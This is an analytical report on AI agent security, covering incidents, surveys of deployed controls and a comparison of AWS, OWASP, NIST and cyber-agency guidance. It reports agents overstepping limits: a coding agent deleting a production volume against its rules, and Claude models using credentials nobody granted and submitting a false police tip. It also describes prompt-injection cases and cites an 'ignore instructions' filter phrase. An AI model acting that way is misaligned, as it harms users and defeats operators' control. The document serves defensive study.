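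Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip doesn't fit this, because no restriction was in the agent's way. Anthropic says the model was apparently just producing example content. Bot Mutiny describes two other cases that fit better. In one, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. In the other, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and searched a database without paying the fee.

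Like the PocketOS agent, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials that nobody had given it. A calculation of what an agent may do is therefore incomplete if it covers only the permissions that the company granted. Let $P$ be those permissions, and let $C_1, \dots, C_k$ be what each credential within the agent's reach allows. What the agent can actually do is at least

$$P \cup C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_k.$$

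At PocketOS, a single credential gave access to the whole Railway account. Searching for and deleting stray credentials is dull, but it is probably one of the easiest ways to prevent a similar deletion.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. According to Bot Mutiny, it also built tools that blocked every case in the report when it tested them. This test is necessary but weak, because Anthropic already knew about those cases when it built the tools.

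### Access tokens stolen from the maker of a chat agent

The attacker who stole the business records didn't need to deceive a model. Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts. The security company Mandiant found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's code storage between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

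From August 8 to at least August 18, the intruder used the tokens to copy records from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group said in an early account that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. The group believed the intruder mainly wanted passwords and keys to other systems, which people often paste into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and reported no sign that anyone had misused them.

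The tokens were valid and belonged to an application customers had approved, so Salesforce had no obvious reason to refuse them. Three controls could have limited the theft: permissions restricted to the records Drift needed, tokens that worked only from Drift's network addresses, and an alert for unusually large exports. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on August 20. The intruder had deleted the export jobs to hide the theft, but Google said the audit logs were unaffected, so customers could still use them to investigate what was taken.

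### The five cases by layer

The last column gives the control that would most likely have prevented the harm or reduced it.

| Case | Context layer | Access layer | Audit layer | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | By its own account, the agent took a production volume for part of staging | A token made for domains could delete storage, with no confirmation or delay | PocketOS noticed within minutes | A token limited to changing domains, or a 48-hour delay on deletions |
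| AWS Cost Explorer disruption, December 2025 | No public detail | The role was too broad, and AWS required no peer review | No public detail on how AWS noticed | A narrower role, with human approval for deletions |
| Amazon retail incident, March 2026 | An AI tool relied on an outdated wiki | Amazon's systems let one error spread too far | No public detail on how Amazon noticed | A visible date on the source, and a trial on a small part of the site |
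| False police tip, July 2026 | The instructions didn't mention forms | The agent could submit forms on live websites | Anthropic took 72 days to find it | A tool that can read pages but not send forms |
| Drift token theft, August 2025 | Not a factor | An intruder could use the stolen tokens to export records | Logs survived, but the theft went on for at least ten days | Narrower tokens that work only from Drift's network |

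### Did the model fail, or did the permissions?

Amazon says the Cost Explorer disruption happened because the permissions failed. Crane blames both Cursor, whose agent broke its rules, and Railway, whose token allowed too much. One way to compare these explanations is to ask whether a more careful model with the same permissions would have avoided the harm, and whether the same model would have avoided it with narrower permissions.

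In the PocketOS incident, a more careful model would have asked before deleting anything, and the same model could not have done any damage with a token that only allowed it to change domains. The Cost Explorer disruption looks similar, if the press account of Kiro is right. In both cases the harm required a bad decision by the model and a permission that was too broad, so "user error, not AI" leaves out one of the causes.

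The other three cases are less balanced. The Drift theft depended entirely on credentials and permissions, so a better model would not have helped. The retail incident had little to do with the AI tool's own permissions. Narrower permissions would have stopped the police tip, but only because the agent's task didn't require sending forms. An agent that books appointments has to send forms, and no permission check can verify that what it writes is true, so a false statement from that agent is mainly a model failure.

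Both explanations also leave out the information the agent was working from. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. If the PocketOS agent's explanation is accurate, that agent was also wrong about which environment it was changing. An agent that can make changes should get a reliable label for its environment, and the software should check that label before any deletion.

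Even so, companies should usually fix permissions first. PocketOS was using what Crane describes as the best model available, with safety rules in its configuration, and could not have known that the model would ignore or misread them. But it could have used a test volume to find out in a minute that the token could delete storage. A limit on the token also stays in place when the company changes models.

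After any accident, an agent's permissions look too broad, because they allowed whatever it did. But an agent that cleans up old storage has to be able to delete some of it. Blaming an accident on broad permissions is useful only if the company could have removed the permission without stopping the agent from doing its work. The PocketOS incident clearly meets that condition, because changing a domain never requires deleting a database. The Cost Explorer incident is harder to judge because Amazon hasn't published what the engineer's role was for.

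The PocketOS agent began looking for a token after a credential didn't work. A persistent agent may also search for another route when a gateway refuses a call, so a company that introduces strict rules without removing stray credentials could see more of these searches. The company should treat an attempt to read a credentials file after repeated refusals as a reason to stop the agent.

### What published incidents cannot show

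Incident reports contain almost nothing about harm that controls prevented. If another company's agent tried to delete a database last April and its token lacked permission, the agent got an error message and nobody wrote about it. The five cases therefore can't show how well any control works. To measure that, somebody would have to count the harmful calls made by similar agents with and without the control.

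Near misses would help show which controls are missing, but companies rarely publish them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* is an exception. It reports that models had used various misconfigurations in the company's sandboxes without compromising any outside system. Anthropic has also added a classifier that blocks a tool call if the model seems to be trying to escape a test, then ends the task and alerts a person. Because a blocked attempt doesn't become an incident, it will go unreported unless Anthropic chooses to publish it.

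The same gap affects prompt injection. In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed that it had fixed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot found by researchers at Aim Security. An attacker could have extracted a company's data by sending an email with hidden instructions, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. This is good evidence that the attack was possible, but it doesn't show how often criminals succeed with similar attacks.

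Many failures never become public. The PocketOS deletion became known because the company's founder posted about it, and the Cost Explorer disruption because employees talked to a newspaper. Anthropic chose to publish the police tip. A company whose agent sends a few hundred wrong refunds has little reason to tell anyone, and may not have noticed. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent sudden, dramatic failures relative to slow, dull ones. They may also make companies that disclose failures look worse than those that say nothing.

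A company can miss incidents when it searches its own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a security test, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other incidents as serious.

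It is also hard to calculate a meaningful rate from these numbers. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is lower by a factor of about 2,500, mainly because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which the model probably had no internet access. Neither rate is a good estimate for a company's own agents, because all four incidents came from tests built by one partner and the models ran without their usual security safeguards. For the retailer, the relevant denominator would be the number of tasks in which an agent like its own could have issued a wrong refund, and none of the published cases includes that figure.

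## How many deployed agents have these controls

Published incidents can't show how many agents have these controls. Researchers have tried to count the controls by reading vendors' documentation, scanning the internet for open tool servers and asking companies about their own practice. All of these methods could miss the retailer's refund agent. It has no public documentation, its tools are probably on a private network, and the manager who answers a survey may not know how the agent signs in.

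### What vendors document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as they stood on December 31, 2025. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things through tools and handle varied tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could set up without engineering skills. Twelve of the 30 are chat assistants with tools, five work mainly through a browser or computer screen, and 13 are business agent platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

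The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources, and a second person checked every entry. They did not test whether any control worked.

| Control | Agents with public documentation of it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent's tools may do | 8 |
| User approval | 3 developer tools ask before sensitive operations such as editing files; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments |
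| Monitoring | 10 show a detailed trace of actions; 6 show only summarized reasoning |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its model | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

These numbers are low, but vendors may have controls they don't disclose. A vendor that runs every agent in a sandbox and never mentions it looks the same in public documents as a vendor with no sandbox. Staufer and colleagues therefore write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent. Of the 240 entries on safety (eight fields for each agent), 135 had no information. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

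The nine documented sandboxes can therefore be treated as a minimum, assuming vendors describe their products accurately. The count of safety reports is more reliable because it covers only what companies published. Companies may have tested more than four agents, but customers can't see unpublished results.

The business platforms are the least documented, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Even complete documentation wouldn't show which protections are in use, because these platforms often let the customer decide. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default when a company creates an agent, but agents that start automatically after an event can run without approval. A yes-or-no table entry can't capture that difference.

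### What scans of MCP servers find

A scan tests live software, so it doesn't depend on what vendors disclose. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible MCP servers (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, 2026). They sent each one the message that opens an MCP session and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were real MCP servers.

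Of the 7,973 servers, 40.6% offered tools without any authentication, 29.0% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.5% used OAuth. The researchers examined a random sample of the servers without authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database with more than 5,000 records that anyone could query.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) combined eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and fully tested 414 of them. Of the 414, 91.8% lacked OAuth, though a server without OAuth may still require a key. In the one run that counted servers whose tools ran without any credential, 106 of 464 (22.8%) did.

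The two scans disagree in both directions:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 40.6% | 22.8% |
| No OAuth | 69.5% | 91.8% |

The difference in the second row is probably due largely to how Padilla selected servers. Padilla confirmed a server only if it completed the opening exchange, and excluded from the full tests any server that rejected every probe. This likely removed servers that demand a sign-in first, raising the share without OAuth among the rest. The first row may differ because the scans defined an open server differently. Padilla counted a server as open if it required no credential when a program called a tool directly. The scans also drew candidate servers from different sources, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for all public servers.

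On excessive permissions, Padilla found that the 640 servers had 687 tools that required no authentication and whose names or descriptions indicated that they could run commands on the host machine. One server may have dozens of these tools, so the count doesn't show what share of servers have the problem.

Servers that use OAuth can still have security flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each, most often in how the server lets new client programs register themselves. But they had to exclude 316 servers because strict company access controls kept the researchers out. Those servers may well be the best protected, so the finding applies only to servers the researchers could get into.

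Neither scan can reach a server on a company's private network or a developer's laptop. Many public servers also don't look like stable business services, since 193 of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on July 21 were gone three days later. The scans are good evidence that optional authentication leaves many servers open, but they provide little evidence about the servers behind production agents.

### Separate identities: 3% or 43%?

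Surveys can cover private systems by asking the people who run them. Companies that sell agent security sponsored most of the available surveys, including several by the Cloud Security Alliance, which is a non-profit but lets sponsors pay for surveys and help write the questions.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, sponsored by Aembit, which sells identity management for agents. Asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action, 52% of respondents chose an application or workload identity, 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent, and 31% a human user's identity, while 12% were unsure. These add up to 174%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

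A survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, sponsored by Cequence Security, seems to contradict this. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 54.5% of the 202 technology and security leaders surveyed said they required unique identities for all agents and enforced the rule. Another 32.2% required them but didn't enforce the rule consistently, and only 3% said that agents shared or inherited credentials.

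The surveys' different wording probably explains most of the gap between 43% and 3%. A company with 50 agents, five of which share an old service account, would tick both "dedicated identity" and "shared account" in Baron's survey. In the other survey, it would most naturally say that it requires unique identities but doesn't always enforce them, so it would be counted in the 32.2%. A workload identity may also belong to a single agent, which would make it "unique" in that survey but not "dedicated" in Baron's.

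The samples may also differ. In the Cequence survey, 46% of the leaders were expanding agents across several departments, and senior people may know their company's policy better than the exceptions to it. The sponsors' interests don't explain the gap, because both would benefit from a gloomy result. It seems safe to conclude that many companies give some agents their own identity but far fewer do so for every agent.

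### Inventories and audit trails

In the Cequence survey, 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked about something similar in a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, also in January and paid for by Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents. Here 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. The two groups must overlap by at least

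$$68 + 82 - 100 = 50\%.$$

So at least half of the respondents were confident and had also found agents they didn't know about. They aren't necessarily overconfident, because a company that searches every month will find more unknown agents than one that never looks, and will have better grounds for confidence afterwards. It would be more useful to know how long each agent had been running before anybody found it.

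Survey answers about audit trails depend heavily on how precise the question is. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers and includes comments from an executive at the security company Illumio. In the survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both figures come from the same respondents, so differences in sample or sponsor can't explain the 35-point gap.

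The second figure is close to that in the Cequence survey, where just over 46% of respondents said they could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. About half of companies therefore believe they have a usable record. No respondents in these surveys had to produce one, and the refund dispute showed that a log can easily lack the one field that matters.

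Summaries can also make survey answers sound more definite than they were. The executive summary of Baron's report states that 68% of organizations cannot clearly distinguish between human and agent activity. In the detailed results, 32% can do so "very clearly", and the 68% are everyone else. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly.

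### How common are incidents?

In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one "AI agent-related incident" in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that 47% of respondents reported a "security incident involving an AI agent". That survey, conducted in September and November 2025, had 445 respondents and a different sponsor, Zenity, which sells a security platform for agents.

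With random samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points, so the 18-point difference needs another explanation. The most likely one is wording. An agent that crashes a reporting system has caused an incident, but many people wouldn't call it a security incident. The Token Security survey also came two to four months later, when more agents were running. Both sponsors sell protection against such incidents, so again both benefit from high figures.

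The 65% in Mascellino's headline is coincidental and refers to companies where agents had acted outside their intended scope. Such actions may cause no harm, and 29% reported a measurable impact. In the Zenity survey, the similar figure for agents that exceeded their permissions is 53%. Zenity's chief executive nevertheless describes such violations as routine for "9 in 10 organizations", apparently because only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceed their permissions. That would count anyone who answered "rarely" or "don't know" as having a routine problem.

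ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people about AI in their organizations. No security vendor is named as the poll's sponsor. In the poll, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, according to *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). In Baron's survey, by contrast, 64% were moderately or very confident that they could rapidly revoke a misbehaving agent's access.

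These results are compatible, because people can feel confident about stopping an agent even if they don't know how long it would take. ISACA also asked about AI systems in general, and its respondents include auditors and privacy staff who would not be the ones stopping them. ISACA sells AI courses and credentials, so it has an interest in showing a need for training, though a weaker one than a company that sells tools for stopping agents.

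### Which controls are common and which are rare

Policy restrictions and human approval are probably the most common controls on actions. In Baron's survey, 59% used policy-based restrictions for high-impact actions and 53% used human approval or review. In the Token Security survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone while people reviewed riskier ones. Most products in the AI Agent Index have a documented way to stop the agent.

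Checks at the moment of action are much rarer. In the Cequence survey, 34.2% of respondents evaluated an agent's authorization when it acted, and in Baron's, 32% used runtime checks for high-impact actions. The surveys had different samples and sponsors, so their similar results are reassuring. Least privilege is about as rare, at 32.7% in the Cequence survey, although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. In the Token Security survey, 11% of respondents automatically block an agent's action when it exceeds its scope, and 21% have a formal process for retiring agents.

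A low figure doesn't always mean weak protection. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study based on a survey and interviews with people who build agents, found that the interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security. They often achieved security through system design, for example by making an agent read-only. A read-only agent can't issue refunds, so it needs no refund limit, but a survey of runtime checks would count it as unprotected. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, however, and 69% of the agents in the study's survey data retrieve confidential information.

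None of the studies measures how many companies filter retrieved documents by the current user's permissions, set cumulative limits on payments, or store logs where developers can't change them. The studies also don't separate controls that a company chose from those that were on by default, so they can't show how much a vendor's defaults matter.

### How to measure defaults in live accounts

Cloud providers are in the best position to measure this because they hold the settings of every account. Datadog's figures on public storage buckets show that such counts are practical, though Datadog sees only its own customers. A sound study of agent controls would work like this:

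1. **Define the population.** Count only accounts in which an agent changed a record, moved money or sent something out during the past 30 days. This removes demonstrations and abandoned trials.
2. **Draw a random sample.** The provider supplies the full list of accounts and an outside auditor picks from it. Volunteers won't do, because companies that are proud of their settings are more likely to take part.
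3. **Read the settings.** For each control, record whether it is on, whether it was on when the account opened, and whether anybody has changed it since.
4. **Test a smaller group.** With the customer's consent, send a harmless forbidden call, such as an oversized refund on a dummy order. Check that the gateway refuses it and that the log has the user, the arguments and the rule. This catches a policy engine whose only rule permits everything.
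5. **Publish the questions and counts.** Aggregate figures don't identify customers, and other providers can repeat the same test.

The sample needn't be large. To estimate a share to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence and the least favourable true value of 50%, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}067 \text{ accounts}.$$

The study should report results both by account and by agent, because the two can differ widely. If 90 small companies each run one agent without a gateway and ten large ones each run 100 agents behind one, only 10% of accounts have the control, but 92% of agents do. A provider could truthfully advertise the 92% figure even though nine out of ten of its customers had no gateway.

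The auditor could measure the effect of a default by comparing accounts opened in the month before a provider changes it with those opened in the month after. If tool-call logging is on in 20% of the earlier accounts and 90% of the later ones, the new default is almost certainly the main reason. Checking the later accounts again after six months would show how many customers had switched logging off. A high number would suggest that logging costs too much or interferes with their work.

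## How far to follow a cloud vendor's guidance

A company deploying an agent now can't wait for a study of live accounts. The most detailed instructions come from its cloud provider, which knows its own products better than any outsider but earns more when customers use them. NIST, the security non-profit OWASP and six national cyber agencies have published guidance on many of the same topics, so the company can compare AWS's advice with theirs.

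### What AWS tells its customers

AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* is a control framework for coding agents, such as those the retailer's developers might use to build the refund agent. It lists seven risks, the most severe first.

| Risk | Main treatments |
|---|---|
| R001: planted instructions | Keep the agent that reads outside text apart from the one that takes trusted actions. Have a person approve irreversible actions. |
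| R002: leaked data and overly broad settings | Write down security requirements and scan the code against them. |
| R003: uncontrolled changes reaching production | Require approval before code joins the main version. Run agents in sandboxes. |
| R004: outdated, vulnerable or invented software packages | Scan dependencies and use a registry of approved packages. |
| R005: uncontrolled access through MCP and other tools | Limit tools and permissions, and audit tool calls. |
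| R006: plausible but wrong code | Combine automated tests with review by a model. |
| R007: changes nobody asked for | Review a specification of what must and must not change. |

AWS sorts the controls by whether they follow fixed rules, depend on a model's judgment or need a person. Some of its advice is specific enough to use immediately. Each MCP server should get its own credential with narrow permissions instead of the developer's. The model that reviews code should be different from the one that wrote it, because two sessions of the same model can miss the same errors. In Kiro, developers should avoid setting `autoApprove` to `["*"]`, which removes the approval prompt from every tool call.

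AWS's suggested order is less convincing. AWS advises teams to start with specifications and "steering" documents, which are written security rules that the coding agent loads at the start of each session. But steering is an instruction in a prompt, and AWS acknowledges in the same article that it doesn't guarantee secure code. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warn against relying on prompts to limit what an agent reveals. A team with one free afternoon should use it to remove broad credentials from developers' laptops, and write the steering document later.

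AWS's prescriptive guidance, the guide with the short list of log fields, covers AI systems in general. AWS recommends ten controls, including narrow roles, encryption and keeping data in a chosen region. In one example that fits the retailer well, an agent that answers questions about orders has permission to call the order-status function and no other internal tool.

AWS also gives a weak example, a filter that checks users' messages for phrases such as "ignore instructions" and "override", then rejects, rewrites or flags them. The fraudster who wanted his refund on "my new card" used neither phrase, and an honest customer might well write "can you override the return deadline?" The filter is easy to add and may catch attacks that people copy from the internet. The retailer can use it to flag messages but shouldn't let it reject them automatically.

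### Where AWS's responsibility ends

Cloud providers divide security duties with their customers under an arrangement called shared responsibility. In AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the company takes charge of security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure, and leaves security "in" the cloud to the customer. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* applies this division to the service that hosts agents. For the refund agent, it works out roughly like this:

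| Part | AWS's job | The retailer's job |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Host it securely and keep it available | Choose it, test it and decide what its output may trigger |
| Gateway | Run and patch it | Attach a policy and close every route around it |
| Rules | Apply them as written | Decide what they should say |
| Data permissions | Enforce the permissions the retailer sets | Set them, and match each session to the right customer |
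| Harm to a customer | Not covered by the security lists | Answer the customer, then look at its contracts |

AWS lets customers write policies in ordinary language and converts them to Cedar, but the retailer is still responsible for checking the result.

It is easy to overlook that AgentCore doesn't check whether a session belongs to the user who asks for it, so the retailer's own software has to. If that software accepts any session ID a browser sends, a customer who obtains another customer's session ID could continue that person's conversation.

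The division of responsibility also depends on which product the customer chooses. AWS offers a managed "harness", a ready-made program that runs the agent loop. In August, AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) disclosed a flaw in it. A signed-in caller could write a tool call into the last message of a request, and the harness might run the tool without calling the model. AWS had already fixed this for every customer, with no action needed on their part. But AWS's *Security and access controls* explains that agents on AgentCore Runtime without the harness don't get this protection, so their developers have to reject these messages themselves.

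AWS wrote the code in the managed harness that acted on the forged tool calls. Its statement to government customers that the layer which acts on a model's output is "fully under your control" therefore isn't quite true of that harness. A $100 limit at the gateway would presumably still have held, because the gateway checks calls regardless of where they came from.

Many companies want more help than this division promises. In an Omdia survey that TechTarget's *Security highlights from AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025) reports, 92% of organisations believed cloud providers should help secure their workloads, although shared responsibility doesn't require it. (Omdia's analysts have business relationships with technology vendors.)

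AWS's lists divide security work but don't settle who is liable for an agent's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the chatbot didn't move money. Still, a retailer whose agent sends a customer's refund to a stranger should expect to repay the customer before disputing responsibility with its suppliers.

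### What NIST, OWASP and the cyber agencies add

NIST has so far raised more questions than it has answered. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to test how existing identity standards work for agents. Its questions include how a company can apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how it can tie an agent's action to the person who approved it. The candidate standards include OAuth, MCP, SPIFFE, which gives software cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across systems.

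According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. But NIST's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls it "potential". AWS is therefore selling answers to questions that NIST treats as open. Those answers may be good, but NIST has no guide yet to check them against. The project's first phase wouldn't help the retailer much anyway, because Booth and colleagues want to start with agents that companies use internally and leave public-facing ones for later.

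OWASP publishes free guidance on software security. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* came out on December 9, 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts, according to OWASP (2025). Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, defines the ten risks:

- ASI01, goal hijack: planted text gives the agent someone else's objective.
- ASI02, tool misuse: the agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way.
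- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse: the agent inherits more authority than it should have.
- ASI04, supply chain: a tool or other component from outside is malicious.
- ASI05, unexpected code execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code.
- ASI06, memory and context poisoning: false content affects later tasks.
- ASI07, insecure communication between agents: an attacker forges or changes their messages.
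- ASI08, cascading failures: one error spreads through several agents.
- ASI09, exploitation of human trust: a confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.
- ASI10, rogue agents: a compromised or misaligned agent pursues other ends.

AWS's seven risks cover the first four fairly well and the fifth in part. They have no direct counterpart to the last five, mainly because AWS wrote the framework for coding agents. A company that applied it unchanged to a refund agent would miss the fraudster who planted a false approval in the agent's memory. It might also miss ASI09. In Sotiropoulos's example, an assistant relies on a poisoned memory to verify a supplier payment, then tells a finance employee that the payment is verified, and the employee approves the fraud. AWS warns about approvers who click "yes" by reflex, but this employee may have read the explanation carefully.

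OWASP isn't fully independent of the vendors. Its expert review board includes members from AWS, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as NIST and the Alan Turing Institute (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). AWS also cites OWASP and notes that OWASP refers to AWS's scheme for classifying agents. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. OWASP's leaders do criticise the platforms, however. Sotiropoulos describes agent registries from AWS, Microsoft and others as proprietary and incomplete, though with valuable features.

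The six cyber agencies are the most cautious. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider simpler solutions, including dropping a low-value process. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released this guidance with its partners on May 1.

| Question | AWS | Sotiropoulos, for OWASP | Cyber agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Separate the agent that reads outside text from the one that acts | Don't trust instructions from users or other agents | Filter inputs and use several overlapping controls |
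| Permissions | A role no broader than those of the people who can invoke the agent | Credentials tied to one workflow | Minimum permissions, and temporary credentials for high-impact actions |
| Human approval | For irreversible actions, with more autonomy as evidence grows | Approval for each action | Designers or operators, not the agent, decide when to require it |
| Records | CloudTrail and CloudWatch, matched by request ID | Log everything with its origin | Several independent monitors, and no agent can write to the logs |
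| Several clouds | A general framework with AWS examples | One control layer across platforms is the eventual goal | No platform-specific advice |
| Whether to use an agent | Start with one that suggests actions for approval | No threshold | Only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |

AWS's technical advice overlaps heavily with that of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to every file. An insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the insider was not allowed to delete them. AWS's rule about the agent's role would prevent this, because it stops people from using the agent to do anything they could not do themselves.

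AWS gives details about its own products that a company can't get from a government document. The agencies recommend putting controls wherever information enters or leaves a system. AWS tells customers that anyone who can reach the runtime directly will bypass the gateway's policies, and names the setting that prevents this.

None of the three gives a procedure for leaving a platform. AWS has an obvious reason to omit one, but the outside bodies omit it too. AWS also mostly assumes that deploying an agent is the right choice. It wants to move government teams "from deliberation to scoped agent pilots", and its scheme for classifying agents has four levels of autonomy but none for using ordinary software instead.

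The agencies are cautious partly because they have to deal with the consequences of breaches and gain little when a retailer saves on customer service. Their guidance isn't entirely consistent, because it restricts agents to low-risk tasks but also recommends controls for high-impact ones. They justify the restriction by saying that immature testing methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. That is a good reason not to trust the model's behaviour, but a weaker reason not to rely on a limit in a payment service, which the retailer can test exactly.

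### Three ways to use the guidance

A retailer with a small security team could adopt the platform's controls and set them up as AWS recommends. When researchers reported the harness flaw, AWS fixed it for everyone, whereas a company with its own agent program would have had to find the flaw first. In Omdia's survey, 73% of organisations preferred their cloud providers' security features, and 67% said this was because the features work well with the provider's other products. AWS also has a reputation to protect and earns nothing from advice such as narrowing an agent's role, so there is little reason to suspect a hidden motive.

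The weakness of this position is that AWS's defaults can be too permissive. AWS warns that the policies its command-line tool generates are too broad for production. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that AWS's starter toolkit created roles with broad privileges across the customer's account. Sessions in the managed harness run on the public network unless the customer changes the setting. AWS's documentation discloses much of this, but a company then has to read and apply a long production guide, which takes more expertise than accepting the defaults.

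Other companies would rather own their controls. Only 8% of organisations in Omdia's survey used a single cloud provider. If the retailer's refund agent runs on AWS and its marketing agent on Google's cloud, one set of rules for both is easier to understand than two. A company that can leave a vendor has more bargaining power when prices rise, and it doesn't rely on that vendor for advice about when to use fewer of the vendor's products.

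Much of what these controls need is already open, including OAuth, MCP, OpenTelemetry and Cedar. AWS says Cedar's users outside AWS include Cloudflare and MongoDB. In August 2026 AWS also released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier calls. Its `sum_within` function calculates a running total, so a Dogwood policy can express the $300 daily limit that Cedar alone can't. AgentCore's policy feature supports Dogwood, but using an open language doesn't guarantee that leaving AWS will be easy. Wiggers notes in *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* that the reference interpreter, the free program that runs the rules, isn't ready for production. AWS has since introduced a local engine for Dogwood, which may help.

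The obvious objection is cost. Suppose running its own gateway takes half the time of an engineer who costs the retailer $200,000 a year. With 2,000 refunds a day, that comes to

$$\frac{\$100{,}000}{2{,}000 \times 365} \approx \$0.14 \text{ per refund}.$$

The retailer could afford this, but a shop with 100 refunds a day would pay about $2.74 per refund. One engineer working half-time also can't answer an alarm every night. Defenders of vendor-neutral controls can reply that a company can rent the gateway and still own the rules, the test cases and a copy of the records, which are the hardest parts to recreate.

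The third option is to treat AWS's guidance as a minimum and add what the outside bodies recommend. This combines AWS's knowledge of how its gateway fails with advice from cyber agencies, which have no reason to encourage a purchase. However, a team of three that accepts every recommendation from four organisations may finish none of them, and treating all of AWS's guidance as a minimum would mean including the phrase filter. A company should therefore sort the recommendations before it adopts them.

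This third position seems best for a mid-sized retailer, provided that it does the sorting and keeps its rules and records portable. A company that already runs important agents on three clouds has more reason to pay for neutral controls, while one with a single read-only agent can reasonably just follow AWS's production guide.

AWS's financial interest in a recommendation is a useful guide to how much checking it needs. Advice that costs AWS money or earns it nothing, such as using fewer permissions, is easy to believe. Advice to buy another AWS product needs support from a source outside AWS. The company deploying the agents should look hardest for advice that AWS has reason to leave out, such as handling simple refunds with a web form instead of an agent.

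### The retailer's decision

Suppose a retailer with 400 employees, three of whom work on security, is deciding which AWS recommendations to follow. It sorts them into facts about a product, security practices with outside support, and choices about acceptable risk. AWS is the best source for product facts, though the retailer can test them. Outside support is a reason to adopt a practice without much debate. The retailer has to decide for itself how much risk to accept.

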